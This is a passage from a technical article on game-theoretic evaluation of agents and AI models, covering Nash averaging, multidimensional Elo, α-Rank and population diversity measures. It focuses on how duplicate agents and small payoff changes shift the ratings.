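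Clones split the original agent's equilibrium weight, but each keeps its rating. In rock-paper-scissors with ten identical scissors agents, each has a weight of only 1/30 but still has a rating of 0. An evaluator who ranked agents by weight would wrongly conclude that copying scissors had made it worse.

### Why copies drop out, and an exception

The same argument works in general. If two agents are clones, every other agent earns the same against either of them, so only their combined weight affects anyone's payoff. An equilibrium of the original game therefore remains an equilibrium however the original agent's weight is split between the clones. Conversely, combining the clones' weights in any equilibrium of the game with the added clone gives an equilibrium of the original game. If the original game has only one equilibrium, adding a clone cannot change the ratings.

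Balduzzi and colleagues state the result for all antisymmetric matrices, but their proof leaves out a step. When a game has several equilibria, the rating also depends on which one has the highest entropy, and a copy can change that. Suppose that A and B tie with each other and both beat C and D. The log-odds of A and B against the other two agents are:

| | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
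| B | 3 | 1 |

Every mix of A and B is an equilibrium. The most even mix gives each a weight of one half, so C's rating is −2 and D's is −2.5. If the population gains a copy of B, the most even mix gives A, B and the copy one third each. C's rating falls to −2.33 and D's rises to −2, so D now ranks above C.

The exception is narrow because it needs an exact coincidence, such as the tie between A and B, and measured win rates rarely produce one unless the number of games is small. It also cannot move the leading agents out of first place, because any agent with positive weight in some equilibrium has a rating of 0 in all of them. The problem is more serious outside two-player zero-sum games. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a game of Chicken in which duplicating one action changes which equilibrium has the highest entropy.

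The argument for clones also covers mixtures if payoffs are win rates minus one half. It does not carry over to log-odds, because a mixture's log-odds generally differ from the average of its strategies' log-odds. For example, an agent that tosses a coin between a strategy that wins 99% of the time and one that wins 50% of the time wins 74.5% overall. Its log-odds are 1.07, while the average of the two strategies' log-odds is 2.3. With log-odds, the method therefore protects against copies but not in general against agents that randomise between existing ones.

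### A small change that moves a rating by 1.5

Nash averaging is continuous only in a weak sense. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if no entry of the payoff matrix is off by more than $\epsilon$, no opponent can gain more than $\epsilon$ against the equilibrium mix. The theorem does not cover the weights or the ratings, and they show with an example that a small change in the payoffs can make the equilibrium jump.

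The example adds a clear ranking to a cycle, a little at a time. In the cycle, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with log-odds of 1. In the ranking, X is 1 better than Y, and Y is 1 better than Z. Multiplying the ranking by $\epsilon$ and adding it to the cycle gives log-odds of $1+\epsilon$ for X against Y, $1+\epsilon$ for Y against Z and $2\epsilon - 1$ for X against Z. Up to $\epsilon = 1/2$, X does not beat Z, and the equilibrium weights are

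$$\left(\frac{1+\epsilon}{3},\ \frac{1-2\epsilon}{3},\ \frac{1+\epsilon}{3}\right).$$

Beyond one half, X beats both of the others and takes all the weight. These are the values on either side of the threshold:

| | $\epsilon = 0.49$ | $\epsilon = 0.51$ |
|---|---|---|
| X's win rate against Z | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Weights of X, Y, Z | 0.497, 0.007, 0.497 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Rating of X | 0 | 0 |
| Rating of Y | 0 | −1.51 |
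| Rating of Z | 0 | −0.02 |

Y falls from a tie for first to a distant last, although its own results have barely changed. Below the threshold, Y's wins against Z offset its losses to X, but above it those wins no longer count. Evaluators would need about 40,000 games between X and Z to be reasonably sure that a win rate of 50.5% is really above one half, so with ordinary amounts of data, chance can determine which side of the threshold a population falls on.

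The invariance theorem covers only exact copies. Near-clones can cause the same problem as noise, because a developer's slightly improved variant can change the result of a close pairing that determines which agents get the weight.

One way to prevent jumps in the weights is to subtract a penalty from each player's payoff in the meta-game, as Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) do in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*. A common choice is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$, which is larger when the weight is concentrated on a few agents. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, and the weights change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the payoffs, though this multiple grows as the penalty shrinks.

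This penalty is not invariant, however, because it treats two clones as separate strategies. In the game with two scissors and $\lambda = 1$, the equilibrium weights are about 0.36 for rock, 0.27 for paper and 0.18 for each scissors. Against this mix, rock earns +0.09, paper 0 and scissors −0.09, so adding the copy again breaks the tie. With $\lambda = 0.1$, every payoff is within about 0.01 of zero. Using this penalty therefore means trading protection against copies for protection against noise. Balduzzi and colleagues mention a similar trade-off for an older way of smoothing equilibria, which is more stable but not invariant.

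Ma and colleagues developed the method to choose agents separately for each situation, such as a language model for each prompt. They tested it on ten language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 8,742 prompts and preferences from three judges. An opponent who knew the true preferences could gain an average of 0.380 against prompt-specific equilibria, 0.395 against prompt-specific Bradley-Terry ratings and 0.423 against a single equilibrium for all prompts. Adapting to the prompt therefore mattered more than using an equilibrium. In a driving task with five agents, the opponent could gain 0.066 against situation-specific equilibria, 0.099 against situation-specific ratings and 0.105 against a single equilibrium, so adapting to the situation and using an equilibrium helped by similar amounts.

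### Cyclic results among Go programs

Nash averaging can report that the agents in a cycle tie, but the ratings do not say who beats whom. Balduzzi and colleagues address this with a separate method, multidimensional Elo. It starts by splitting the log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part:

$$A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij},$$

where $r_i$ is the mean of agent $i$'s row. The transitive part is what one number per agent can express. The cyclic part $C$ is the remainder, and each of its rows adds up to zero. Elo in effect uses only the first part.

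The split between a game's transitive and cyclic parts depends on how many copies of each strategy are included. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no transitive part, because every row averages 0. With a second scissors, the transitive part puts rock ahead of paper by 0.5. Rock actually loses to paper by 1, so the cyclic part is −1.5. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proposes calling a game predominantly transitive if its transitive part is larger than its cyclic part. With ten scissors, the transitive part accounts for 64% of the sum of squared payoffs, so rock-paper-scissors would be predominantly transitive by this criterion.

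Multidimensional Elo keeps the ordinary ratings and approximates the cyclic part with extra numbers. The simplest version gives each player two more, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and predicts log-odds of

$$r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j.$$

Each player $i$ can be plotted as the point $(x_i, y_i)$ on a plane. The added term gives player $i$ an advantage over player $j$ if $j$ lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from $i$ around the origin. Three players at the corners of a triangle around the origin reproduce rock-paper-scissors, since each has an advantage over the next one anticlockwise.

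Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. Three of these programs form a cycle: a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning; a version with a policy network, which suggests moves; and Zen.

| | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
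| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while multidimensional Elo predicts all three correctly. Over all eight programs, the prediction error (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for multidimensional Elo.

This comparison shows that the extra numbers can describe the cycle, but it is weak evidence that they would predict new results. A close fit was to be expected because eight programs have only 28 pairings, and the method uses three numbers per program, or 24 in total, though constraints leave fewer of them free.

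In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) ran a stricter test by hiding 20% of the pairings in a range of games, fitting each model to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden results. Averaged over the games, multidimensional Elo predicted worse than their own model, which uses two numbers per player instead of three. When their model finds a clear ranking, one number represents the player's strength and the other represents how consistently the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones.

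Multidimensional Elo may have performed worse partly because of how Bertrand and colleagues fitted it. On artificial data that followed the Elo model exactly, plain Elo predicted almost perfectly, while multidimensional Elo had a typical error of about five percentage points. Multidimensional Elo includes plain Elo as a special case, so a good fit should have done just as well.

Multidimensional Elo is also not clone invariant, as Lanctot and colleagues point out in their work on voting methods. Its main rating $r_i$ is still a uniform average of log-odds. In the game with two scissors, the extra numbers can compensate for the duplicate, so every prediction stays correct. But rock's main rating still rises above paper's, and a leaderboard based on the main ratings would put rock first.

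Applying Nash averaging to the three Go programs raises another difficulty. The policy version won every game against Zen, and a win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, as Bertrand and colleagues note, so an evaluator has to cap it. With a cap of 99%, the weights are 79% for the value version, 7% for the policy version and 14% for Zen. With a cap of 99.9%, they are 85%, 5% and 10%. All three programs have a rating of 0 under either cap, but the rating of a weaker program outside the cycle would depend on the cap.

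### How people tied for first at Atari

Nash averaging also applies when agents face tasks instead of one another. One player of the meta-game picks an agent to maximize the score, and the other picks a task to minimize it. Balduzzi and colleagues use a larger symmetric game in which both players pick agents and tasks, but Lanctot and colleagues prove that the simpler game above gives the same answer. An agent's rating is its average score across tasks, weighted by the equilibrium strategy of the player who picks tasks.

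Balduzzi and colleagues collected published scores of 20 agents on 54 games from the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark built from Atari video games. Most of the agents were learning programs, many of them variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), but they also included human players and random play. Since one game may award tens of points and another tens of thousands, they rescaled each game's scores so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1.

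The results came from several papers and included real duplicates. Three pairs of entries have identical averages. These entries would distort the games' difficulty ratings under a uniform average over agents, but none received any weight at equilibrium, so they could not do so here.

Five of the 54 games received all the weight:

| Game | Weight | Mean rescaled score of the 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
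| Double Dunk | 0.318 | 0.370 |
| Centipede | 0.287 | 0.146 |
| Private Eye | 0.215 | 0.079 |
| Asterix | 0.133 | 0.166 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.047 | 0.074 |

With these weights, human players tied for first with four programs at 0.354. By uniform average, humans ranked eighth of the 20 with 0.470, while the best program scored 0.755. The program with the third-highest uniform average, 0.590, dropped to 0.214. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had not yet surpassed people at Atari, and had only appeared to because the benchmark contained too many games that suited programs.

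The selection of games explains the tie. On Private Eye, the best agent scores 1 by construction, so a mean of 0.079 implies that the other 19 average about 0.03. Montezuma's Revenge is similar. Both games require long exploration before any reward appears, and people were then much better at this than most programs. A player who wants low scores will choose such games against a typical program. Adding humans to the mix of agents defends against that choice, so humans receive weight. By the definition of an equilibrium, all agents with positive weight have the same rating, so the tie is not evidence that the five agents were equally good at Atari.

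A made-up case shows that a single game can be enough to produce a tie. Suppose a program scores 1 on 53 games and 0 on a 54th, while a person scores 0.5 on each of the 53 games and 1 on the 54th. Their uniform averages are 0.98 for the program and 0.51 for the person. Nash averaging treats the 53 games as one game because neither agent's score varies across them, which makes them clones. At equilibrium, the clones share a weight of two thirds, the 54th game has a weight of one third, and both agents have a rating of 0.67. The ratings would be the same with 5,300 clones. An agent can rank first alone only if it outscores the others on some weighting of the games where its own score is lowest.

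The Atari result is therefore best read as showing that, in 2018, no program in the data did well enough on every kind of game to make the human scores redundant. In 2020, Badia and colleagues published Agent57, which exceeded the standard human score on all 57 games of a slightly larger set. An agent that does better on every game has a higher rating under any choice of weights, so human players could no longer tie for first.

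Balduzzi and colleagues computed the Atari weights with a standard solver, which finds an equilibrium but not necessarily the maximum-entropy one. Every equilibrium gives the leaders the same value, but the ratings of the other agents could depend on which one the solver returned.

### Different agents, different games

Lanctot and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight learning programs on 54 Atari games and then added human and random play. The change in the result was large:

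| | Eight programs | With human and random play |
|---|---|---|
| Tied for first | A3C, distributional DQN, Rainbow, dueling network | A3C, distributional DQN, Rainbow, human |
| Shared rating | 0.389 | 0.425 |
| Games with positive weight | Assault 0.36, Boxing 0.29, Breakout 0.26, Venture 0.09 | Montezuma's Revenge 0.40, Breakout 0.39, Gopher 0.17, Asterix 0.03 |

Only Breakout appears in both lists of games, and 50 of the 54 games have no influence on the ratings in either case. Rainbow outscored each rival on most of the games that had a clear winner, both before and after the additions, but Nash averaging never gave it sole first place.

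This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because human and random play are not copies of anything in the original set. A new agent with unusual strengths can alter the equilibrium by changing which games are hard for the best mix of agents. A newcomer can also change the rescaled scores. If it scores ten times the old record on some game, every earlier agent's rescaled score there falls to about 0.1 or less, and the game becomes attractive to a player who wants low scores. A very weak newcomer can also shift the scale by setting a new minimum. An exact clone never sets a new maximum or minimum, so rescaling preserves the protection against copies, but it weakens Balduzzi and colleagues' broader claim that poor agents cannot bias the results. Lanctot and colleagues added both newcomers at once, so their test does not separate these effects.

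The raw Atari scores can't be used directly, because Nash averaging would put all the weight on a single game, Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000, lower than any score in the other games. Win rates provide a common scale for comparing agents with each other, but someone has to choose a scale for comparing scores across tasks, and that choice affects which tasks receive weight.

The same pattern appeared with language models. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to AgentBench, a 2023 benchmark on which 25 models attempted eight tasks, such as operating a database or solving puzzles. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. Nash averaging gave web shopping a weight of 0.865 and household tasks the remaining 0.135. With these weights, GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

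Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control of the weights away from the user, "for good or ill". An evaluator who thinks that web shopping should count for a tenth of the total cannot assign it that weight, and adding more tasks of an important kind has no effect if those tasks are clones. Lanctot and colleagues object to this last point, since an evaluator may repeat a kind of task because it is important.

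## α-Rank and evolving populations

Nash averaging needs an equilibrium, but outside two-player zero-sum games, equilibria are hard to compute and there may be many to choose from. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere proposed α-Rank, a rating method that avoids both problems. It models the agents as spreading through a population by evolution, and rates each agent by the share of time the population would spend playing it in the long run. The method works for any number of players, but adding copies of an agent changes the ratings even in rock-paper-scissors.

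### From one mutant to a ranking

The evolving population in α-Rank is imaginary and separate from the set of agents under evaluation. It has $m$ individuals (50 in the inventors' examples), each of whom plays one of those agents. In a symmetric two-player game, everyone starts with the same strategy. Very rarely, one individual switches to a different strategy, chosen at random. This is the mutant. The model then repeatedly picks two individuals and lets the first copy the second with probability

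$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(f_1 - f_2)}},$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are their payoffs. The number $\alpha$ is the selection strength. At $\alpha = 0$, copying is a coin toss and payoffs don't matter. If the second individual earns 2 more than the first, the chance of copying is 55% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and nearly 100% at $\alpha = 5$.

Copying continues until the mutant's strategy has either died out or taken over, and mutations are so rare that this happens before the next one. Let $u$ be the mutant's payoff against the old strategy minus the old strategy's payoff against the mutant. Whenever the number of mutants changes, it is $e^{\alpha u}$ times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. The probability that a single mutant takes over is therefore

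$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha u}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha u}},$$

or $1/m$ if $u = 0$. For a paper mutant among rock players, $u = 1 - (-1) = 2$. With $m = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it takes over 18% of the time. A mutant that ties takes over 2% of the time, and one that loses about once in 100,000 attempts.

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a process that moves randomly between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state is a strategy that the whole population plays. The probability of moving from one strategy to another is the probability that the mutant plays the new strategy, multiplied by $\rho$. Because every mutant has some chance of taking over, the share of time the chain spends in each state in the long run is the same wherever it starts. α-Rank orders the agents by these shares. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy's share is one third at any $\alpha$.

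*α-Rank: Multi-Agent Evaluation by Evolution* recommends raising $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing. Under such strong selection, winning mutants almost always take over and losing ones almost never do, so the ranking depends on which agent wins each matchup, not by how much. The population ends up in a group of strategies that it can enter but not leave, called a Markov-Conley chain. An agent that beats all the others forms such a group alone and gets the entire share.

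### Several players with different roles

For games with more players, or with players in different roles, α-Rank uses one evolving population per role. A state is now a profile, which lists the strategy each population plays. Only one population has a mutant at a time, so $u$ is the change in that player's payoff while the other players' strategies stay fixed. This step doesn't require the game to be symmetric or zero-sum, and nobody has to choose among equilibria.

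The amount of computation α-Rank needs depends on the number of profiles. A game with six players and four strategies each has 4,096 profiles, and each profile has only 18 neighbours, so most entries in the table of transition probabilities are zero. "α-Rank: Multi-Agent Evaluation by Evolution" describes the method as tractable because its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of profiles. But the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players, so large games still require a lot of computation.

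One of their examples has two people who want to spend the evening together. The first prefers the opera and the second prefers a film. If they go to the same place, the one who prefers it earns 3 and the other earns 2. If they go to different places, both earn 0. Under strong selection, both populations choose the opera half the time and the film the other half, and they almost never choose different places.

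If the evaluator lists the first player's opera strategy twice, then by the same formulas the populations spend two thirds of the time at the opera instead of half. The easiest way to leave the film outcome is through the first player, who gives up a payoff of 2, while the second player would give up 3. Two possible mutants can now start that change. The easiest way to leave the opera outcome is through the second player, who still has only one film strategy. The populations are therefore twice as likely to leave the film outcome as the opera outcome.

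### Two scissors under strong selection

The game with a second scissors can also be solved by hand, as an illustration of the published formulas rather than an experimental result. The mutant is equally likely to play any of the three strategies the population is not playing. Under strong selection, only paper can replace a population of rock players, rock can replace a population playing either scissors, and either scissors can replace a population of paper players. The two scissors tie, so a mutant playing one replaces a population playing the other with probability $1/m$.

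Let $r$, $p$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the long-run shares. In the long run, the population must leave each strategy as often as it enters it. After cancelling the common factor of one third, this gives

$$\text{rock: } r = s_1 + s_2, \qquad \text{paper: } 2p = r, \qquad \text{scissors 1: } s_1 + \frac{s_1}{m} = p + \frac{s_2}{m},$$

with a matching equation for the second scissors. The two scissors equations together imply $s_1 = s_2 = p$. The shares must add up to 1, so rock gets 0.4, and paper and each scissors get 0.2. The full formula gives the same shares to four decimal places with $m = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, so selection does not have to be very strong for this result.

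Paper loses share because two kinds of mutant can now displace it instead of one. With one copy of scissors, it takes an average of two mutants to get one that beats the current strategy, whichever strategy that is. With two copies, it takes an average of three mutants to get one that beats rock or scissors, but only one and a half to get one that beats paper. With $k$ copies of scissors, rock's share is $k/(2k+1)$, while paper and each copy of scissors have $1/(2k+1)$. With ten copies, rock has 0.48 and every other strategy has 0.05. Rock's share cannot exceed one half, because the population must pass through scissors before it returns to rock, and it spends as much time on scissors as on rock on average.

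Under strong selection, adding any number of copies of an agent with no long-run share doesn't change the ratings, provided that the agent has no exact ties with the agents that do have a share. Once the population has left such an agent and its copies, it never returns to them. Copies do change the ratings when they belong to a cycle that the population keeps going around, or when they affect how easily the population moves between two stable outcomes, as in the opera example.

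### Probability mass and payoff

α-Rank rates a strategy by its probability in a distribution. *Deviation Ratings*, by Marris and colleagues, calls this a mass rating and lists α-Rank among the methods that are not clone invariant. The alternative is a payoff rating, which Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, define as a strategy's expected payoff when the players choose according to a given distribution and that strategy is the one played. Nash averaging is the payoff rating for the maximum-entropy equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

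In the game with two scissors, the choice between mass and payoff can be separated from the choice of distribution:

| | Rock | Paper | Each scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, mass | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Equilibrium, payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α-Rank, mass | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| α-Rank, payoff | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

At equilibrium, the two copies of scissors simply split the one third that scissors had alone. α-Rank gives 0.4 to rock, 0.2 to paper and a combined 0.4 to the two scissors, so adding the copy has also shifted mass between different strategies. An evaluator who merged the copies after computing the ratings would still rank paper last.

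Scoring strategies by payoff instead of mass does not solve this by itself. α-Rank's distribution depends on the copies, so rock earns +0.2 against it and scissors earns −0.2. The equilibrium payoffs stay at 0, in line with the invariance theorem of Balduzzi and colleagues.

The two approaches also differ when no strategy has copies. Marris and colleagues (2022) study a version of the game in which rock always beats scissors, paper beats rock 80% of the time and scissors beats paper 70% of the time. The equilibrium weights are 0.2 for rock, 0.5 for paper and 0.3 for scissors, and each strategy wins half of its games against this mix. α-Rank ignores the margins and gives each strategy one third. Against that uniform mix, rock wins 56.7% of the time, paper 53.3% and scissors 40%. Both methods therefore rate the three strategies equally, α-Rank by mass and the equilibrium method by payoff.

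The shift is arguably acceptable, because α-Rank is meant to describe which strategies survive, and paper would face more challengers if developers really did release two scissors programs for every paper program. In most evaluations, however, the number of copies reflects what the evaluator happened to collect. Letting the two scissors programs share a single chance of appearing as the mutant would return the shares of rock, paper and the scissors pair to one third each, but this requires knowing which agents are copies.

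Splitting mass between duplicates can also mislead a reader on its own. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses α-Rank to analyse a tournament and interprets nearly all the mass on one agent as a sign of a champion that beats most opponents. This reading is right for a population without duplicates. If two copies of the champion entered, each would get half of the mass, and neither would look like a champion by this test.

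### Go, chess, soccer and poker

Omidshafiei and colleagues first applied α-Rank to seven versions of AlphaGo. In the long run, the evolving population spent all its time on the full version, which combines a policy network, a value network and simulated games. The researchers found no cycles, but their dataset did not include Zen, which was part of the cycle that Balduzzi and colleagues described. Extra copies of the six weaker versions would not have changed the ranking.

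Their chess data came from 56 snapshots of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself, taken during a single training run. The snapshot at 99.4% of training came first with a share of 0.39, followed by the one at 93.9% with 0.22. More training did not always improve a snapshot's rank. The one at 86.4% came fifth, ahead of those at 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%. Neighbouring snapshots may well be near-clones, and several of them had positive shares. The exact values could therefore depend on how often the researchers saved the program, but we can't tell how much from the shares alone.

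Cycles were common among ten agents trained for two-against-two simulated soccer. Six of the ten kept a share under strong selection, and the top three were the same agents that the original soccer study had found strongest. Adding a copy of one of the agents could change a result like this.

The poker experiments used the extension to several players. For Kuhn poker, a tiny version of the game, the inventors ranked 64 profiles with three players and 256 with four. The strategies came from successive rounds of a training procedure, and the profile in which everyone used the last round's strategy finished in the top five both times. Leduc poker is about 50 times larger than two-player Kuhn poker. Its three strategies per player also came from successive stages of training, but the profile with both players' earliest strategies received the entire share.

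Researchers still use α-Rank. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing search algorithms and compared them with 15 established algorithms on more than 400 games and other test environments. They ranked the algorithms within each game using α-Rank, then combined the rankings with a voting method. The 15 established algorithms are all forms of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating possible continuations. If two of them play almost identically in a game and belong to a cycle there, they can change the order of the other algorithms in that game's ranking.

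### How many games the ranking needs

The calculations so far assume that the payoffs are known exactly. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how many games are needed when they are not. Under strong selection, it is enough to know which of two strategies earns a player more against each combination of opponents. Suppose that payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$ and that any two such payoffs differ by at least $\Delta$. With $K$ players and $|S|$ profiles, the ranking is exactly right with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if each profile has more than

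$$\frac{8M^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S|K}{\delta}$$

games. For ten agents in a two-player game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 95% confidence, a smallest gap of 0.1 requires about 7,200 games per profile. A gap of 0.02 requires about 180,000. One near-clone can therefore raise the requirement for the whole population, and an exact copy makes $\Delta$ zero, so the guarantee no longer applies.

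This is a worst-case bound. In simulations with weaker selection, Rowland and colleagues needed on the order of 1,000 games per profile for reasonably accurate shares in soccer and three-player Kuhn poker, and more as $\alpha$ increased. They also designed a procedure that keeps a confidence interval for each payoff and stops testing a pair of strategies once their intervals no longer overlap. Soccer requires 900 such comparisons, and the stricter versions of the procedure used all 100,000 games they were allowed. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing a small overlap cut the number of games played roughly tenfold but gave up the guarantee. Knowing that a game is symmetric can help even more. In a small game with two strategies, it reduced the number of games played from 244 to 20.

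Exact copies prevent the procedure from reliably finishing. Adding a copy of one soccer agent would create 22 comparisons between equal payoffs, and Rowland and colleagues note that no adaptive procedure can always settle such ties in finite time. An evaluator could stop anyway and use the measured order, but strong selection would then treat a chance difference as real. In the game with two scissors, suppose the second appears to beat the first by a tiny margin. Whenever the second then appears as a mutant, it replaces the first, and the shares become 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Rock stays at 0.4 and paper at 0.2, so paper now ranks between two identical programs.

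Rowland and colleagues show this uncertainty by computing the highest and lowest share that each profile could have, given the confidence intervals. If only the order of the two scissors were unsettled, each one's share could range from 0.1 to 0.3, while the shares of rock and paper would be exact. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) instead proposes choosing each game by how much its result is likely to reveal about the final ranking, and criticises the earlier procedure for settling comparisons regardless of their effect on that ranking. Choosing games this way should avoid wasting them on copies of agents that have no long-run share. It may still use games to determine the order of two copies within a cycle, because that order affects their shares.

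## Selecting distinct agents for a training population

Evaluators often have to accept whatever agents exist, but developers who train agents against one another build the population themselves. After each round of training, they must decide whether the new agent adds anything. Keeping near-copies wastes computing time on repeated behaviour. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a geometric test of whether an agent adds something new and built a training algorithm on the same idea.

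### The gamescape

An agent's row in the payoff matrix lists its results against every member of the population, and these numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point. In rock-paper-scissors, rock is (0, −1, +1), paper is (+1, 0, −1) and scissors is (−1, +1, 0). Mixing agents averages their rows, so the mixtures of rock and paper fill the line between their points, and the mixtures of all three fill a triangle with random play at its centre. Balduzzi and colleagues call this shape the gamescape. It contains every payoff profile the population can reach by mixing its agents.

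A redundant agent's point lies within the shape that the others already span. A second scissors agent, for example, has the same point as the first, at the scissors corner of the triangle. Because it is also an opponent, it adds a fourth coordinate to every point, but this coordinate repeats the third, and dropping it gives back the original triangle. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that redundant agents never change the gamescape in this sense, but they can change its size. With the extra coordinate, the triangle's area grows from 2.60 to 3.35, because the difference between rock's and paper's results against scissors is now counted twice. Anyone who compares gamescapes by area should therefore use the same list of opponents for each.

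The test can be strict. If every payoff is the difference between the two agents' ratings, all the rows of the payoff matrix lie on one line, and every agent between the strongest and the weakest is redundant.

### Measuring a whole population

In a game full of cycles, asking which single agent is best makes little sense, so Balduzzi and colleagues compare populations instead. One player picks agents from population $P$, the other picks from population $Q$, and both play an equilibrium of the resulting meta-game, with weights $p$ and $q$. The relative population performance is the first player's expected payoff:

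$$v(P,Q) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,p_i\,q_j.$$

If one player has rock, paper and scissors and the other has only rock and paper, the first player does best by choosing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which earns 1/3 per game against either rock or paper. Duplicating either player's options doesn't change this result, because copies add no new mixtures. Enlarging a population's gamescape by adding agents never lowers its performance against any other population.

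The measure does not show how well a population exploits weak opponents. For example, a population of weaker rock-paper-scissors agents, whose paper beats rock only slightly more than half the time, would tie with a population whose paper always beats rock, because both can mix evenly and guarantee 0. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the second population would win far more.

Effective diversity is meant to capture this difference. With $p$ for the maximum-entropy equilibrium weights of a single population, it is

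$$d(P) = \sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij},0)\,p_i\,p_j.$$

Effective diversity is the average amount an agent wins when both players draw from the equilibrium mix, with losses counted as zero. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each of the three winning pairs comes up with probability 1/9, so the effective diversity is 1/3. With a second scissors, each copy has a weight of 1/6. Paper against rock still contributes 1/9, and the four winning pairs that involve a scissors program contribute 1/18 each, so the total is still 1/3.

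Simpler measures do change. Suppose that the distance between two agents is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are identical:

| | One scissors | Two scissors | Ten scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Average distance between pairs | 1 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Effective diversity | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A plain count rewards copying, while the average distance penalises it.

However, adding a redundant agent can still change effective diversity. If the population gains an agent that chooses among the three options at random, this agent ties with everyone, and the most even equilibrium gives all four agents a weight of one quarter. Effective diversity then falls to 3/16, or 0.19, although the gamescape has not changed. A copy of the random player lowers it further, to 0.12. Copies do not affect the measure when the original game has a unique equilibrium, but they can otherwise.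 The measure is also zero whenever one agent beats all the others, so adding a much stronger agent can reduce a population's effective diversity to zero, even though a developer who wanted a strong population would still add that agent.

### Training on strengths

The training algorithm belongs to the policy-space response oracles (PSRO) family. In each round, these algorithms add a new agent trained to beat an equilibrium mix of the current ones. Hennes and colleagues later ran the same loop with a language model.

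An agent that beats the population's equilibrium mix always enlarges the gamescape, because no mixture of existing agents can beat that mix. But the loop stalls once some mixture of the population is an equilibrium of the whole game. For example, no agent can beat an even mixture of the three feeble rock-paper-scissors agents, so the loop has no new agent to train and never finds the decisive versions.

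Balduzzi and colleagues instead use the response to the rectified Nash equilibrium. Each agent with positive equilibrium weight is the starting point for a new agent, which trains only against opponents that the original beats or ties with, in proportion to their equilibrium weights. Rock, for example, trains to beat scissors by more and ignores its losses to paper. In the feeble game, this makes all three agents more decisive. Training on weaknesses would make them less decisive and shrink the gamescape, since rock would become more like scissors to cope with paper.

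Copies don't distort the mix of opponents here, because they split the weight a single agent would get. But they waste training, because each copy with positive weight starts its own training run. Balduzzi and colleagues also acknowledge that if every agent has some peculiar flaw that only a specialist can exploit, the algorithm fills the population with specialists that can do nothing else well.

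They tested it on two games about dividing a budget. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly distributes ten coins over three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. It is easy to find cycles. For example, (5,5,0) beats (4,3,3), (6,2,2) beats (5,5,0), and (4,3,3) beats (6,2,2). In differentiable Lotto, nine customers stand at random positions in a square. Each agent places several servers and divides one unit of mass among them. Its payoff depends on how strongly its servers attract the customers compared with the opponent's. The payoff changes smoothly when servers move slightly, so agents can learn by following its slope.

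The experiments compared the rectified method with three alternatives: self-play, in which an agent trains against its own latest version; the ordinary response to the equilibrium mix; and a response to the uniform mix of all agents so far. Every method had the same training budget, which did not include the computation needed to fill in the payoff matrix. The rectified method had positive relative population performance against all three alternatives in both games, across a wide range of budgets. The equilibrium and uniform methods performed about equally well, and self-play did worst.

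Some of the other methods' advantage over self-play came from keeping old agents, because their whole populations were compared with self-play's final agent alone. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every agent that self-play had produced, it still came last in Lotto, by a smaller margin, but in Blotto it slightly outperformed the equilibrium and uniform methods. Only the rectified method enlarged the gamescape's area at every step in Lotto.

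### Different play and different results

Gamescapes represent only agents' results, not how they play. Two agents that play differently can beat the same opponents. In Blotto, for example, the allocations (5,5,0) and (0,5,5) look very different, but both beat (4,3,3) and (4,4,2). Agents that play almost identically can also lose to different opponents. The allocations (4,3,3) and (4,4,2) differ by the position of one coin, but (4,3,3) loses to (5,4,1) and ties with (5,2,3), while (4,4,2) ties with (5,4,1) and loses to (5,2,3).

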